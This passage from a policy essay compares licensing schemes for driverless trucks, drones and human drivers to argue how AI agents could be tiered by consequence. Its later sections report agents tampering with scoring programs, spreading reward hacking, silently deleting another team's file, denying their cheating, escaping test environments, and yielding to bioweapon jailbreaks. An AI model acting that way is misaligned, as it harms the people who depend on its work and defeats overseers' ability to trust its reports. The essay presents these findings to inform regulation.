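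A manufacturer has to test with a driver in the seat, then without one, before it can apply to operate commercially. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires 500,000 miles of testing at each stage for heavy trucks, including at least 100,000 in California. It requires 50,000 miles at each stage for most lighter vehicles and 10,000 for vehicles with a top speed of 25 miles per hour.

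Even with a permit, heavy driverless trucks must keep to specified routes. They may not use local roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less, except on a direct route between places such as depots, distribution centres and fuel stations. These restrictions limit how much people and property are exposed to the trucks, which is mostly not a factor in the licence groups for human drivers.

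At least initially, California's rules prohibit using driverless trucks for hazardous materials that require placards, liquids in bulk tanks, oversize loads and household moves, according to *California sets rules for driverless trucking*, an article in CCJ, a trade magazine for truck fleets. The rules also generally prohibit heavy driverless passenger vehicles, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The main exception is for public bodies and universities, which may operate driverless transit vehicles of up to 14,001 pounds.

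These exclusions closely match the limits on a commercial learner's permit. A human learner can later remove those limits by earning endorsements, but California has set no test that would let a driverless truck carry gasoline. Exclusions like these would also be useful in an agent licence, because a regulator that can't yet say what would make an activity safe could choose not to permit it in the first version.

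Federal rules require much less advance approval. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, has for almost ten years asked companies to assess the safety of their own automated vehicles and publish the results, but these assessments are voluntary and the agency doesn't approve them. As Covington explains, manufacturers must still meet federal vehicle safety standards and report certain crashes and defects. The California rules may not last in their present form, since the state's Teamsters union has promised to challenge them in court and some politicians want to overturn them.

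### Who holds the licence when there is no driver

In Europe, the drone's operator holds the authorisation. Crew training is one of the 17 objectives, so the operator's case has to cover the pilot's competence. EASA expects that some drones will be so automated that no pilot can intervene, and their operators would still need authorisation.

Part 108 would also make the organisation responsible, rather than tying each flight to an individually certified pilot, according to Commercial UAV News. Each operator would appoint an operations supervisor with final authority over safety, but the FAA would not certify that person, according to *Part 108 Explained*, a guide from the training company Pilot Institute.

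California gives the permit to the manufacturer, which includes a company that installs a driving system in someone else's truck. A haulage company that buys such a truck can use it only while the manufacturer's permit is valid. If the DMV suspended that permit, every customer would have to stop using the system at once, including those that had done nothing wrong. Regulators of AI agents face the same choice between licensing the operator and licensing the developer, and the drone and truck precedents differ on it.

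People who can take control of a driverless truck still need individual licences. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, anyone who steers or brakes a truck remotely needs the right class of licence and any endorsements required for that vehicle. A remote assistant, who can give the truck advice or a new goal but doesn't drive it, needs only a valid driver's licence. The two roles resemble those of an employee who can make payments through an AI agent's account and one who can only give the agent instructions. The second employee may have more power than a remote assistant, however, since an instruction can be enough to make the agent move money.

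### What replaces the driving test

For a driverless truck, test miles and a "safety case" replace the driving test. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system doesn't pose an unreasonable risk. It must cover, among other things, hardware and software faults, cybersecurity, remote operation and the company's response to incidents. The DMV reviews it and may consult outside experts. As Covington points out, the regulations don't define "unreasonable risk", which leaves much to the reviewers' judgement.

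A million test miles can reveal a driverless truck's common faults but can't show that it is as safe as a human driver in avoiding the rarest and worst outcomes. Even if the truck has no serious crashes in those miles, its true rate of serious crashes could still be as high as three per million miles, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Human truck drivers have fatal crashes far less often than that. The safety case therefore also needs evidence from simulations, engineering analysis and the design itself.

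A road test also examines one person, whereas a permit covers every vehicle that runs the approved system. Expensive testing is therefore worthwhile, because the manufacturer can spread the cost over a whole fleet. But the same fault may exist in every truck, and an update can change how all of them behave overnight. California requires manufacturers to make any updates needed for safety. To make certain changes to its operations, a manufacturer needs an amended permit, which for heavy trucks means an updated safety case and another 250,000 test miles. Human drivers face a much smaller version of this requirement when they retake a test to remove a restriction.

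### Why the precedent is weaker for AI agents

A drone's capacity for harm comes largely from its physical design. EASA's 2023 draft *Guidelines for the calculation of the critical area of Unmanned Aircrafts* says that ground risk depends on the drone's dimensions, its typical kinetic energy and the population density below. The critical area is roughly the patch of ground where a crash would hurt someone. In its response to comments on the draft, EASA calls this area an intrinsic characteristic of the aircraft that doesn't change with the risk of the flight.

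An AI agent has no property equivalent to a drone's weight, which stays the same whatever the drone flies over. The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions and on other people's systems, and those can change without any change to the agent. If a company doubles the balance in an account, the agent that pays invoices from it can lose twice as much.

Regulators can also map the people below a drone. Nobody has a comparable map of what an agent can reach, and the connections aren't always obvious. For example, an agent with access to an employee's email may be able to reset the passwords to several other accounts. SORA covers at most 35 kilometres around a flight, because a drone can travel only so far before it comes down, but an agent can reach a server on another continent as easily as one in the next room.

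SORA is also precise largely because it counts only deaths. It leaves out privacy, security, environmental harm and financial loss, although authorities may consider these separately. It excludes damage to critical infrastructure partly because the risk is hard to quantify and countries differ in how much they care about it. The excluded harms are the main ones that most office agents could cause, so a licensing scheme for agents would have to measure them.

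Another difference is that attackers choose their targets. SORA assumes that a drone that escapes its flight area will head in a random direction, so it uses the average population density of the surrounding land. That is reasonable for a broken radio link or a failed motor, but someone who takes control of an agent through a malicious document will steer it toward the most valuable account they can find. The estimate of possible damage should therefore start from the worst target within the agent's reach, even if most of what it can access is worth little.

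## Whether tiered licences reduce harm, and how people respond to cutoffs

There is little evidence that tiered driver licences reduce crashes. A careful study of California's commercial licence found no effect, and the public figures aren't enough to tell what happened when Britain abolished its separate test for towing heavier trailers. There is firmer evidence that when a rule changes sharply at a certain weight, manufacturers redesign vehicles to fall on the favourable side.

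### Crashes after the commercial licence

California introduced its new commercial licence on 1 January 1989, ahead of most other states. Hagge and Romanowicz (1995), in *Evaluation of California's Commercial Driver License Program*, compared the 48 months before that date with the 48 months after it. They counted fatal accidents nationwide that involved a heavy vehicle and a California-licensed driver. Their comparison group was drivers from Georgia, Pennsylvania, South Carolina and Virginia, which started their programmes later.

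Fatal accidents fell by 13.9 percent among the California drivers, from about 26 a month, but by 19.5 percent in the comparison group. In the main statistical model, California had about two more fatal accidents a month than expected from the comparison states, though this could have been chance. Hagge and Romanowicz also found that the licence had no clear effect on accidents in California that killed or injured someone. California-licensed drivers of heavy vehicles had about 860 of these a month.

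The estimate pointed towards more accidents, which at face value makes a large benefit unlikely. But it relies on the four comparison states to show what would otherwise have happened in California, and their monthly figures were only loosely related to California's. The comparison states also had to start their own programmes before the study period ended, which could have hidden some of the benefit.

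The study was unlikely to detect a modest effect in any case. Its published figures imply that a change of less than about 8 percent would not have stood out from ordinary monthly variation. Drivers also got the new licence only when they first applied or renewed, so the rollout took about four years. If they did so at a steady rate, the programme covered only half of them on average during the study. A 10 percent fall in accidents among the drivers it covered would then have looked like a 5 percent fall overall. Some of those drivers may not have taken the new driving test, because of the waiver for experienced drivers.

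California also had separate licence classes before 1989, so the study tested stricter exams and penalties within a tiered system. It provides little evidence about the effect of introducing tiers. A study of the 19 states that had let people drive a tractor-trailer after a test in a small car would have provided better evidence of that effect.

The federal government's evaluation was meant to measure the effect on crashes but gives no estimate of how many the licence prevented. The Federal Highway Administration checked whether states had limited drivers to one licence, standardised their tests and combined conviction records, and reasoned that these changes would make roads safer. It estimated that states disqualified 871,000 commercial drivers between April 1992 and June 1996. Trucking companies and drivers told the researchers that many of those who left the job when the tests were introduced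 had been poor or dangerous drivers, which would be a real benefit if their opinion is right.

There is even less evidence on the federal training requirement of February 2022. The University of Cincinnati's *National Commercial Driver's License Program Assessment* (2024) examined how well states complied with the licensing rules and did not measure crashes. It found no resource to help states implement the training requirement, and officials said that much of the guidance was incomplete.

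A British experiment suggests that changing the content of a driving test may do little to reduce collisions. The Transport Research Laboratory had some learner drivers take the existing car test and others a revised one, which included following a satnav. According to *The driving test trial*, a summary of the results, the two groups had the same self-reported collision risk in their first six months of driving. Age was the best predictor of collisions, according to the Cabinet Office's *Transforming the Practical Driving Test Final Report*. However, the revised test did not seem harder, and the trial can't show what would happen with no test at all.

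### Fraud and weak enforcement

A licence can't do much good if people can buy one without passing the test, or keep driving after they lose it. Both problems have affected the commercial licence for decades.

The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General began a long series of fraud investigations in October 2001. They covered schemes in 26 states, led to prosecutions in 19 and revealed thousands of corruptly issued licences, according to FleetOwner's *Ensure CDL program integrity urges Office of Inspector General*. The Inspector General's 2006 report, *Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration Oversight of Commercial Driver's License Program*, concluded that the agency had acted against fraud but needed to do more to identify suspect drivers and withdraw their licences.

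Many states let outside companies run the driving test, so the examiners need to be inspected too. Arizona's Auditor General, in *Oversight of Commercial Driver License (CDL) Examination Third Parties* (2023), found that the state had inspected some examiners late and had not always acted on violations. An authority that relied on private firms to test AI agents would also need to budget for inspecting those firms.

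States have also been slow to withdraw licences. In 2019, a driver whose commercial licence should already have been suspended crashed a pickup truck and trailer into a group of motorcycles in New Hampshire, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Investigation* (2021). The Inspector General later found that states often missed or delayed disqualifications that federal rules require. Even a prompt suspension may not stop someone from driving. Heavy Duty Trucking describes a 1998 study that found driving after losing a licence had become more common among truckers, while the old practice of holding several licences had almost disappeared.

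These failures might explain why the licence had no visible effect on crashes, but breaking the licensing rules doesn't always make the roads more dangerous. In 2025, federal officials reported systemic errors in how California issued commercial licences to drivers without a permanent home there (FMCSA, *Letter to California*). California replied in court that its temporary-resident immigrant drivers had crash rates 20 to 25 percent lower than US citizens did (Overdrive, *California says non-domiciled drivers are safer than U.S. citizens*). The comparison covered more than 670,000 drivers and three years of crashes, but it counted crashes per driver, so the difference could mean only that the immigrant drivers drove fewer miles.

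### Britain's removal of the trailer test

Great Britain provides the clearest case of a government moving a licence tier. Only drivers who passed the car test after 1 January 1997 had to take a second test, in a car with a trailer, before towing a heavier trailer. On 16 December 2021, *The Motor Vehicles (Driving Licences) (Amendment) (No. 5) Regulations 2021* (2021) abolished the second test and let everyone with a car licence tow these trailers.

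Truck drivers were in short supply, so the government gave up checks on smaller vehicles to free up examiners and license truck drivers sooner. A regulator of AI agents with too few examiners might face the same choice.

Ministers acted before they had a full assessment of the effects. A House of Lords committee objected to the lack of clear accident data and thought three years was too long to wait for a review, according to the UK Parliament's *Lords Committee criticise Department for Transport over unanswered safety questions*. In an evidence session published by the UK Parliament, committee member Lord Sherbourne said that the Department for Transport seemed to have no data showing a causal link between the test and road safety. He asked how it could then claim that removing the test would not cause more injuries.

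The older figures can't show whether the trailer test reduced accidents. Injury accidents involving a car or van with a trailer fell from 1,442 in 1997 to 474 in 2019, according to the Department for Transport. Accidents involving any car or van roughly halved over the same period, and at that rate towing accidents would have fallen to about 700. The trailer test may have contributed to the additional fall, but so may better trailers, less towing or other changes to driver licensing.

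Training fell sharply once it became voluntary. In a debate recorded in the House of Commons' *Trailer and Towing Safety* (2024), the Labour MP Karin Smyth said that more than 29,000 people had taken the compulsory test in one year, but fewer than 500 joined the voluntary scheme in its first 18 months. She also said that about 30 percent of people had failed the test, even after training. Some people who would have failed it can now tow, so the change is a risk worth measuring, but failing a test doesn't show how often someone would have crashed.

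The government's impact assessment estimated that accidents would have to rise by an average of 14 percent a year to cancel out the benefits of the change. The Regulatory Policy Committee (2021), which reviews such assessments, called this analysis useful and rated the plan for monitoring the effects as good. But with only 474 accidents a year, chance alone can make two years differ by about 13 percent, so a 14 percent rise would barely stand out in one year's figures. The pandemic had also disrupted traffic just before the change.

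The newly entitled drivers are also only some of those who tow. Suppose they do a tenth of all towing, and total towing stays the same. Their accident rate would have to be 2.4 times the old average to raise total accidents by 14 percent. So the overall figures could look reassuring even if these drivers were much more dangerous. A useful evaluation would compare them with drivers who had passed the trailer test, allowing for differences in age and distance driven.

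The regulations required the government to publish a review by mid-December 2024, and officials had begun gathering evidence by March of that year. It is unclear whether they met the deadline. A later analysis by the UK Towing Safety Alliance, reported by Insurance Times, found that collisions involving towed vehicles fell by 17 percent between 2022 and 2025. The fall is encouraging, but the analysis doesn't include any years before the test ended for comparison. It also used incidents on the National Highways network, which covers England's motorways and main roads but not the local streets where many people tow.

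A driving test can only partly address the danger of mechanical faults. In the same analysis, all towing incidents, including breakdowns, rose by 23 percent, and breakdowns made up 77 percent of the total. The alliance blamed ageing vehicles and poor maintenance. Smyth cited a government report that found half of light trailers did not meet safety standards. A driver trained to check the brakes and the hitch may notice such faults, but inspecting the trailer would be a more direct remedy.

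### Products built to fit a cutoff

The best evidence on cutoffs comes from outside licensing, in Japan's fuel economy rules. Japan set targets that dropped in steps as cars got heavier. Suppose cars under 1,250 kilograms must travel 16 kilometres per litre of fuel, and all other cars only 13. A manufacturer whose 1,240-kilogram car travels 14 kilometres per litre can comply by improving the engine or, probably much more cheaply, by adding 10 kilograms.

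Ito and Sallee (2018) showed in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* that car weights rose in response to these rules. Their data covered ten years and two changes to the targets, according to *Working Papers*, a summary from the energy research group E2e. Manufacturers tended to add just enough weight for a car to reach the next step, so unusually many cars clustered there.

In an earlier draft, Ito and Sallee found that about 10 percent of vehicles clustered at the steps in the rules, which were meant to save fuel. They estimated a loss to society of about $1,500 for each car whose weight had changed, because heavier cars impose greater costs on other people, for instance in crashes. The total was about $700 million a year, which implies that the rules affected roughly 470,000 cars annually.

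Licence cutoffs normally encourage buyers to look for a vehicle just light enough to avoid the stricter rules. Truck makers sell models rated at 25,999 or 26,000 pounds, and the drone maker DJI sells models that weigh 249 grams. The existence of these products doesn't show how many customers would otherwise have bought something heavier. To measure that, a researcher would need to find an unusual cluster of weights just below the cutoff, and preferably show that it appeared only after the rule took effect.

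Staying below a cutoff can be harmless or even useful. If a company buys a 26,000-pound truck instead of a 30,000-pound one, the truck will do slightly less damage in a crash. The result is worse if the company replaces one 40,000-pound truck with two 20,000-pound trucks, because two vehicles could then crash and neither driver needs a commercial licence. An operator of AI agents could similarly divide a large payment among several agents.

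Drivers can also respond by switching to a licence from another state. Hagge and Romanowicz worried that some Californians had done this to avoid the new rules, so they left neighbouring states out of their comparison group, although they had no evidence of how often it happened. Agent operators could change jurisdiction more easily than truck drivers, whose licences are tied to where they live.

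### Heavy vehicles outside the tier

Some vehicles heavy enough for a tier are exempt from it. American states may excuse farmers from the commercial licence when they carry their own crops, supplies or machinery within 150 miles of the farm. The distance limit reduces exposure somewhat, and the exemption spares small farms the cost of licensing people who may drive a truck only at harvest. But those people may have had less practice than a haulier's drivers.

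Private motorhomes are exempt because the federal licence covers only vehicles used in commerce. A family on holiday can drive a motorhome that weighs more than 26,000 pounds without one, although some states require a special licence for the largest models. The exemption makes more sense if the licence is meant to regulate an industry whose drivers spend all day on the road than if it is meant to ensure that people can control a heavy vehicle.

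The British towing figures show the weakness of exempting private use. According to Smyth, the trailers in the worst condition were mainly light ones owned by private individuals, rather than caravans or trailers run by responsible companies. Private owners may tow only a few times a year and have no safety department. A licence for AI agents that applied only to businesses would likewise not cover a consumer whose agent can empty a bank account or message thousands of strangers.

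Governments also exempt people who were already doing the activity, as California did with its test waivers and Britain did for drivers who passed their test before 1997. Such exemptions make a new rule easier to introduce because existing drivers can keep working, and years of safe driving are some evidence of skill. A past record is weaker evidence for an AI agent, because an update can change how the agent behaves.

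### Choosing between a cutoff and a sliding scale

A licence needs a cutoff because a person either has to hold one or doesn't. Cutoffs work best when they use a measure that closely tracks the danger and is hard to manipulate. It also helps to place them between clearly different kinds of agent, such as one that can only prepare payments for a person to send and one that can send them itself. An operator can't turn the second into the first by slightly lowering a number.

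Fees, insurance and inspections can increase gradually instead of jumping at a cutoff. Suppose an agent that can spend more than $10,000 a day needs a licence costing $5,000 a year. An operator could avoid the whole fee by lowering its agent's limit from $10,500 to $10,000, which barely reduces the possible damage. If the fee were 50 cents a year for each dollar of the daily limit, the same change would save only $250.

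A sliding scale needs a reliable measurement for every operator, whereas a cutoff needs an exact figure only for operators near it. Under a smooth version of the Japanese rules, carmakers would still have gained by adding weight, though the cars would no longer have clustered at particular steps. A scheme could reasonably use both, with a cutoff to decide who needs a licence and a scale to decide how much insurance the holder must carry.

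Whichever rules they choose, regulators should plan how to measure the effect before the rules begin. Britain's more recent changes suggest that measurement is still difficult. The Department for Transport's *Letter to Earl Russell on safety* discusses a later relaxation of the licence rules, apparently for heavier electric and hydrogen vehicles. It counts only about 2,600 vehicles in scope and sets a review after five years so that more data can accumulate, which it defends on the ground that the risk is low. In the United States, the University of Cincinnati found that police often failed to note on a traffic citation whether the driver held a commercial licence, which makes it harder to penalise the driver properly or to study the results.

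A licensing authority could avoid some of these problems by collecting incident reports for a year or more before the tiers took effect. It could then introduce the tiers in different industries at different times, so that the industries still waiting served as a comparison group. Each report would need to record the agent's permissions, how much work it had done and whether its operator held a licence.

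## Choosing what to tier by: compute, capability, sector, autonomy or consequence

A regulator of AI agents has to choose what to measure before setting any cutoff. The main candidates are the computation used to train the model, what the model can do, the sector the agent works in, how independently it acts, and the consequences its actions can have. Consequence is the best basis for licensing operators because it separates an agent that can empty a bank account from one that can only read meeting transcripts. But it doesn't show how likely an agent is to go wrong, and some AI risks don't depend on an agent's permissions, so developers need separate rules.

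### Training compute

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff set by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model above 10²⁵ operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) counts as having the potential for "systemic risk". Its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, as Clark (2024) explains in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*

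California's law on frontier models, SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the National Law Review. Their developers must publish a transparency report and tell the state about safety incidents, usually within 15 days. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on the most powerful models. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares those laws with California's.

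None of these laws requires a licence. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would introduce three. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations. Data centres and cloud companies would need another if they operate above 10¹⁷ operations per second. A data centre running at that speed would take more than three years to perform 10²⁵ operations, so this licence would apply even to sites too small to train such a model quickly.

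The third ControlAI licence would apply to developers who build applications on a licensed model, but approval would be automatic unless the application made the model significantly more capable. Connecting a model to a company's bank account doesn't make it more capable, so the agent that pays invoices would presumably get automatic approval. ControlAI does include one rule about reach, which would let its regulator forbid a system from accessing outside networks, even with the owner's permission, if the regulator considered the scope of that access unsafe.

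Compute is a convenient measure. It is a single number that a developer can calculate before the model exists, and an authority could check it against records of which chips ran and for how long. People outside the company can only estimate it. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates for Claude models have typically been too high. Kaplan is chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops Claude.

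The same article, published on 4 December, reported that Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The count includes the training that follows the initial stage, according to the forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the post notes that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded 10²⁶ operations.

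Anthropic may therefore still qualify as a frontier developer in California because of one or two large models. But another company could match most of the year's Claude models without training anything that the state counts as a frontier model. The EU's cutoff is ten times lower and covers more models, though it too will become less effective as training takes less compute. Cravath (2026) points to distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs and can get powerful capabilities with a fraction of the operations. Almost two years earlier, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argued more broadly that nearly every major AI regulation relied on the weakening assumption that larger training runs are the main source of new capabilities.

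California's legislators knew about this gap. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) states in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. An earlier draft was broader, but a California State Assembly committee analysis lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among several changes made to address opposition.

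A compute threshold can partly account for hazard. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations but a threshold of only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The placard rules for trucks similarly set lower limits for more dangerous cargo. But lower thresholds only help with hazards the regulator already knows about, and they still treat every use of a model alike.

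### What the model can do

Testing a model directly avoids the problem of cheaper training. Some developers have published safety frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and describe what the company will do if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical training create and use biological or chemical weapons. To test for this, a developer might ask novices to simulate the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how often each group succeeds.

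These frameworks are partly voluntary. California and New York require the largest developers to publish one, but *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, explains that California leaves the risk practices in it largely to the companies. Companies can also loosen their own rules. Until February 2026, Anthropic had promised to stop training a model that crossed a capability threshold unless it could be certain the model would be safe. It then replaced that promise with more flexible responses, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive reasoned that a company shouldn't bind itself alone while competitors race ahead, but a legal cutoff would bind the competitors too.

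Tiering by capability would require a reliable scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units like the pound, which is the same amount of weight on a van as on a truck. A rise of ten points on one benchmark may represent a large improvement or hardly any. A regulator could avoid this problem by asking yes-or-no questions, such as whether novices with the model can complete a dangerous procedure, though people may still disagree about the answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a review of one Anthropic model, agreed with the safety level the company had assigned but argued that the company's process for assigning levels was breaking down.

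Capability is also hard for outsiders to check. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers. A government regulator could demand such evidence but might have to keep it secret.

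The more basic problem for licensing is that a capable model may have nothing important to act on. An older, weaker model with access to a bank account could do more damage than the newest model limited to a read-only folder.

### The sector

The EU AI Act also sorts AI systems by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The Act bans nine practices, including social scoring. The high-risk list includes AI that scores exams, sorts job applications, assesses people for loans, or keeps critical infrastructure safe. Duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027 for most uses on the list and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

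Sector is easy to check when a product has a single purpose, because the developer has to tell customers what it is for. Existing regulators also know their own fields. A financial regulator already understands how payments go wrong, which is one advantage of the FCA's approach in Britain.

The list is in effect a measure of consequence, since it covers uses where a mistake could seriously affect someone's health, safety or rights, but it is too rough for setting tiers. Software that ranks 20 applicants for a café job falls in the same category as software that ranks 200,000 for a national employer. The Commission's examples include credit scoring but not paying a company's bills or deleting its customer records. General-purpose assistants fit the list even less well, because one assistant could rebook a flight, answer a tenant's complaint and move money between accounts in an afternoon.

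### The agent's autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* defines five levels by the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who directs the work and gets help on request. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and can take over at any time. At level 3, the agent takes the lead and consults the user, who can comment but may be unable to take direct control. The user is an approver at level 4 and only an observer at level 5.

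The essay illustrates all five autonomy levels with one research agent, keeping its model, tools and task the same. Developers choose the level when they design how the agent and user will interact, so a weak model can run at level 5 and a strong one at level 1. Issuers of the autonomy certificates the essay proposes would have to check that level, which may not be simple. Someone has to work with an agent to find out whether it consults its user at the right moments, and the essay proposes evaluations in which a user does this.

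Autonomy levels are useful for deciding who was in control when something went wrong. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), from the European think tank Interface, proposes a different set of five levels for this purpose. It bases its approach on Britain's law on automated vehicles, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the driving system. Interface's levels also account for an agent's access to outside tools, which the Knight Institute essay treats separately.

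Tiering licences by autonomy would often put stricter requirements on the less dangerous agent. An agent that converts file formats unsupervised is at level 5, while one that submits a hospital's medicine orders to a pharmacist for approval may be at level 4. The hospital's agent should face the stricter requirements, even though a person checks its work, because people who approve hundreds of routine orders can miss a dangerous one.

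### What the agent's actions can do

A scheme based on consequence would tier agents by the damage their actions could cause, given their permissions. The main factors are an agent's reach and how fully, how quickly and at what cost someone can undo its actions. Singapore includes both factors in its guidance for companies, but that guidance isn't a licensing scheme.

The table compares three agents that run on the same model, which its developer trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

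| | Meeting summariser | Invoice payer | CV screener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Above the EU cutoff, below California's | Same | Same |
| Capability | Same test scores | Same | Same |
| EU high-risk list | Not among the listed examples | Not among the listed examples | Listed |
| Autonomy | Level 5: runs unattended | Level 4: asks before unusual payments | Level 3: consults the recruiter |
| Consequence of a bad failure | A misleading or leaked summary | Loss of the company's bank balance | Many qualified people lose the chance of a job |

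Compute and capability put all the agents in the same tier. The sector list includes the CV screener but not the invoice payer. Autonomy ranks the meeting summariser highest, although the summariser can probably do the least damage. Only consequence, in the last row, gives a reason to treat the invoice payer more strictly than the summariser.

A threshold based on consequence also stays useful longer than one based on compute. If developers learn to train equally capable models with half the computation each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train now will take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and will fall below a threshold of 10²⁶. Inflation aside, a $10,000 payment will do about the same damage whichever model sends it. The operator can therefore switch to a newer model without changing tier, unless the agent's permissions also change.

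The operator can list those permissions, and an authority can compare the list with records held by the bank or other system. This takes more work than reading a weight rating, and the list may understate what the agent can do. There are also far more operators than developers. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor, has criticised proposals for an AI regulator as "a DMV for AI" that would leave models waiting in long queues for approval. The columnist replied that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Sacks's objection would be stronger against a scheme that made every business with an agent wait for approval, so most agents would have to fall below the first cutoff.

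User complaints suggest that incidents can be sorted by how reversible the harm is, and that serious ones are a small share. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about misbehaving agents and uses an AI model to grade the harm. It rates 79 percent as causing no real damage or a loss the user could recover, 17 percent as costly to recover from, and 3.4 percent as irreversible or critical. Nobody has verified the complaints, and they come mainly from technical forums, so they may not represent agents in other kinds of work.

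### Some models misbehave far more than others

Tiering agents by consequence leaves out how likely they are to cause harm, which varies widely between models. The testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It includes a measure of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work or crossing a boundary they should respect. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6 percent and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

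If those rates carried over to paying invoices, 1,000 tasks would produce about 8 cases of cheating with Astra and 628 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Licensing both agents on the same evidence would be absurd. Cheating matters even when the stakes are low. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) quotes the view that such behaviour is a warning about settings where more is at stake.

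A model's cheating rate is a poor basis for licensing tiers, partly because it depends on the agent's surroundings. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and 34 percent cheated even when an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen no earlier work. Tests of single agents could therefore greatly understate how often the same model would cheat in a team.

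How much harm cheating does also depends on what the agent can reach. In one Gray Swan test, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. If its permissions had let it delete only its own team's files, it could not have harmed the other team, whichever model it ran on. Limiting access matters because no leading model seems free of cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five for cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated, though most didn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

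The scheme can account for likelihood through the proof each tier requires. Suppose an authority will accept an average loss of 10 cents per action. An agent whose mistakes cost $100 each may fail once in 1,000 actions, but one whose mistakes cost $10,000 each may fail only once in 100,000. To show these rates with 95 percent confidence by testing alone, the operator would need about 3,000 runs without a failure for the first agent and 300,000 for the second.

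The damage an agent could cause would determine how much evidence its operator needs, and tests of the model's capability and conduct would provide some of it. An operator using Gemini 3.8 Flash could still run an agent in the lowest tier but would struggle to get approval for one that pays invoices. GPT-6.2 Astra's much better score would help an operator but wouldn't be enough to qualify for a high tier. Gray Swan repeats each version of its 25 scenarios five times, which is enough to expose a model that cheats often but may miss a failure that happens once in 100,000 actions. The operator would also need other evidence, such as spending limits that the payment system enforces.

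### Harm that permissions don't control

A chatbot with no tools can still help someone make a weapon. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (September 2026) cited several apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons. The harmful step in such a case is the AI's answer, so a licence for agents that send payments or delete files wouldn't apply.

Gray Swan also measures how well models resist jailbreaks, messages written to get around a model's safeguards. When testers sought help with biological weapons, a single attempt succeeded 2.9 percent of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent of the time against Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had an independent 2.9 percent chance, someone who tried 24 times would be more likely than not to succeed at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, a company may block the account, and a successful jailbreak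 doesn't mean the person can build a weapon. Still, the rates are high enough that the safeguards shouldn't be left to each operator.

The damage from a chatbot's answer depends on who reads it and what they do next. If a regulator treated answering as an action and tiered chatbots by the worst case, all general chatbots would land in the highest tier, including one that a school uses for homework, because a dangerous person could use almost any of them. It is better to intervene at the model, because its developer can remove dangerous knowledge or train it to refuse, and every operator then benefits.

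Other harm occurs before any operator deploys an agent. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) describes a UK evaluation in which agents took unauthorised actions online. This happened during testing, so a licence that began at deployment would have come too late. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms.

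### Which risks still need rules for developers

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* names four catastrophic risks that rules for developers should address: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and the automation of AI research, which could make the other three worse. Anthropic has a stake in such rules, but an operator licence would indeed fail to cover at least part of each risk.

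The gap is widest for biological weapons and automated research. Information alone can contribute to a biological attack, and automated research can take place inside the company that develops the model, with no customer or outside operator. The California Legislature's *CA SB53* already provides a way for large developers to submit confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. California's November recommendations go further, proposing independent testing during training and a power to limit AI that designs its own successors.

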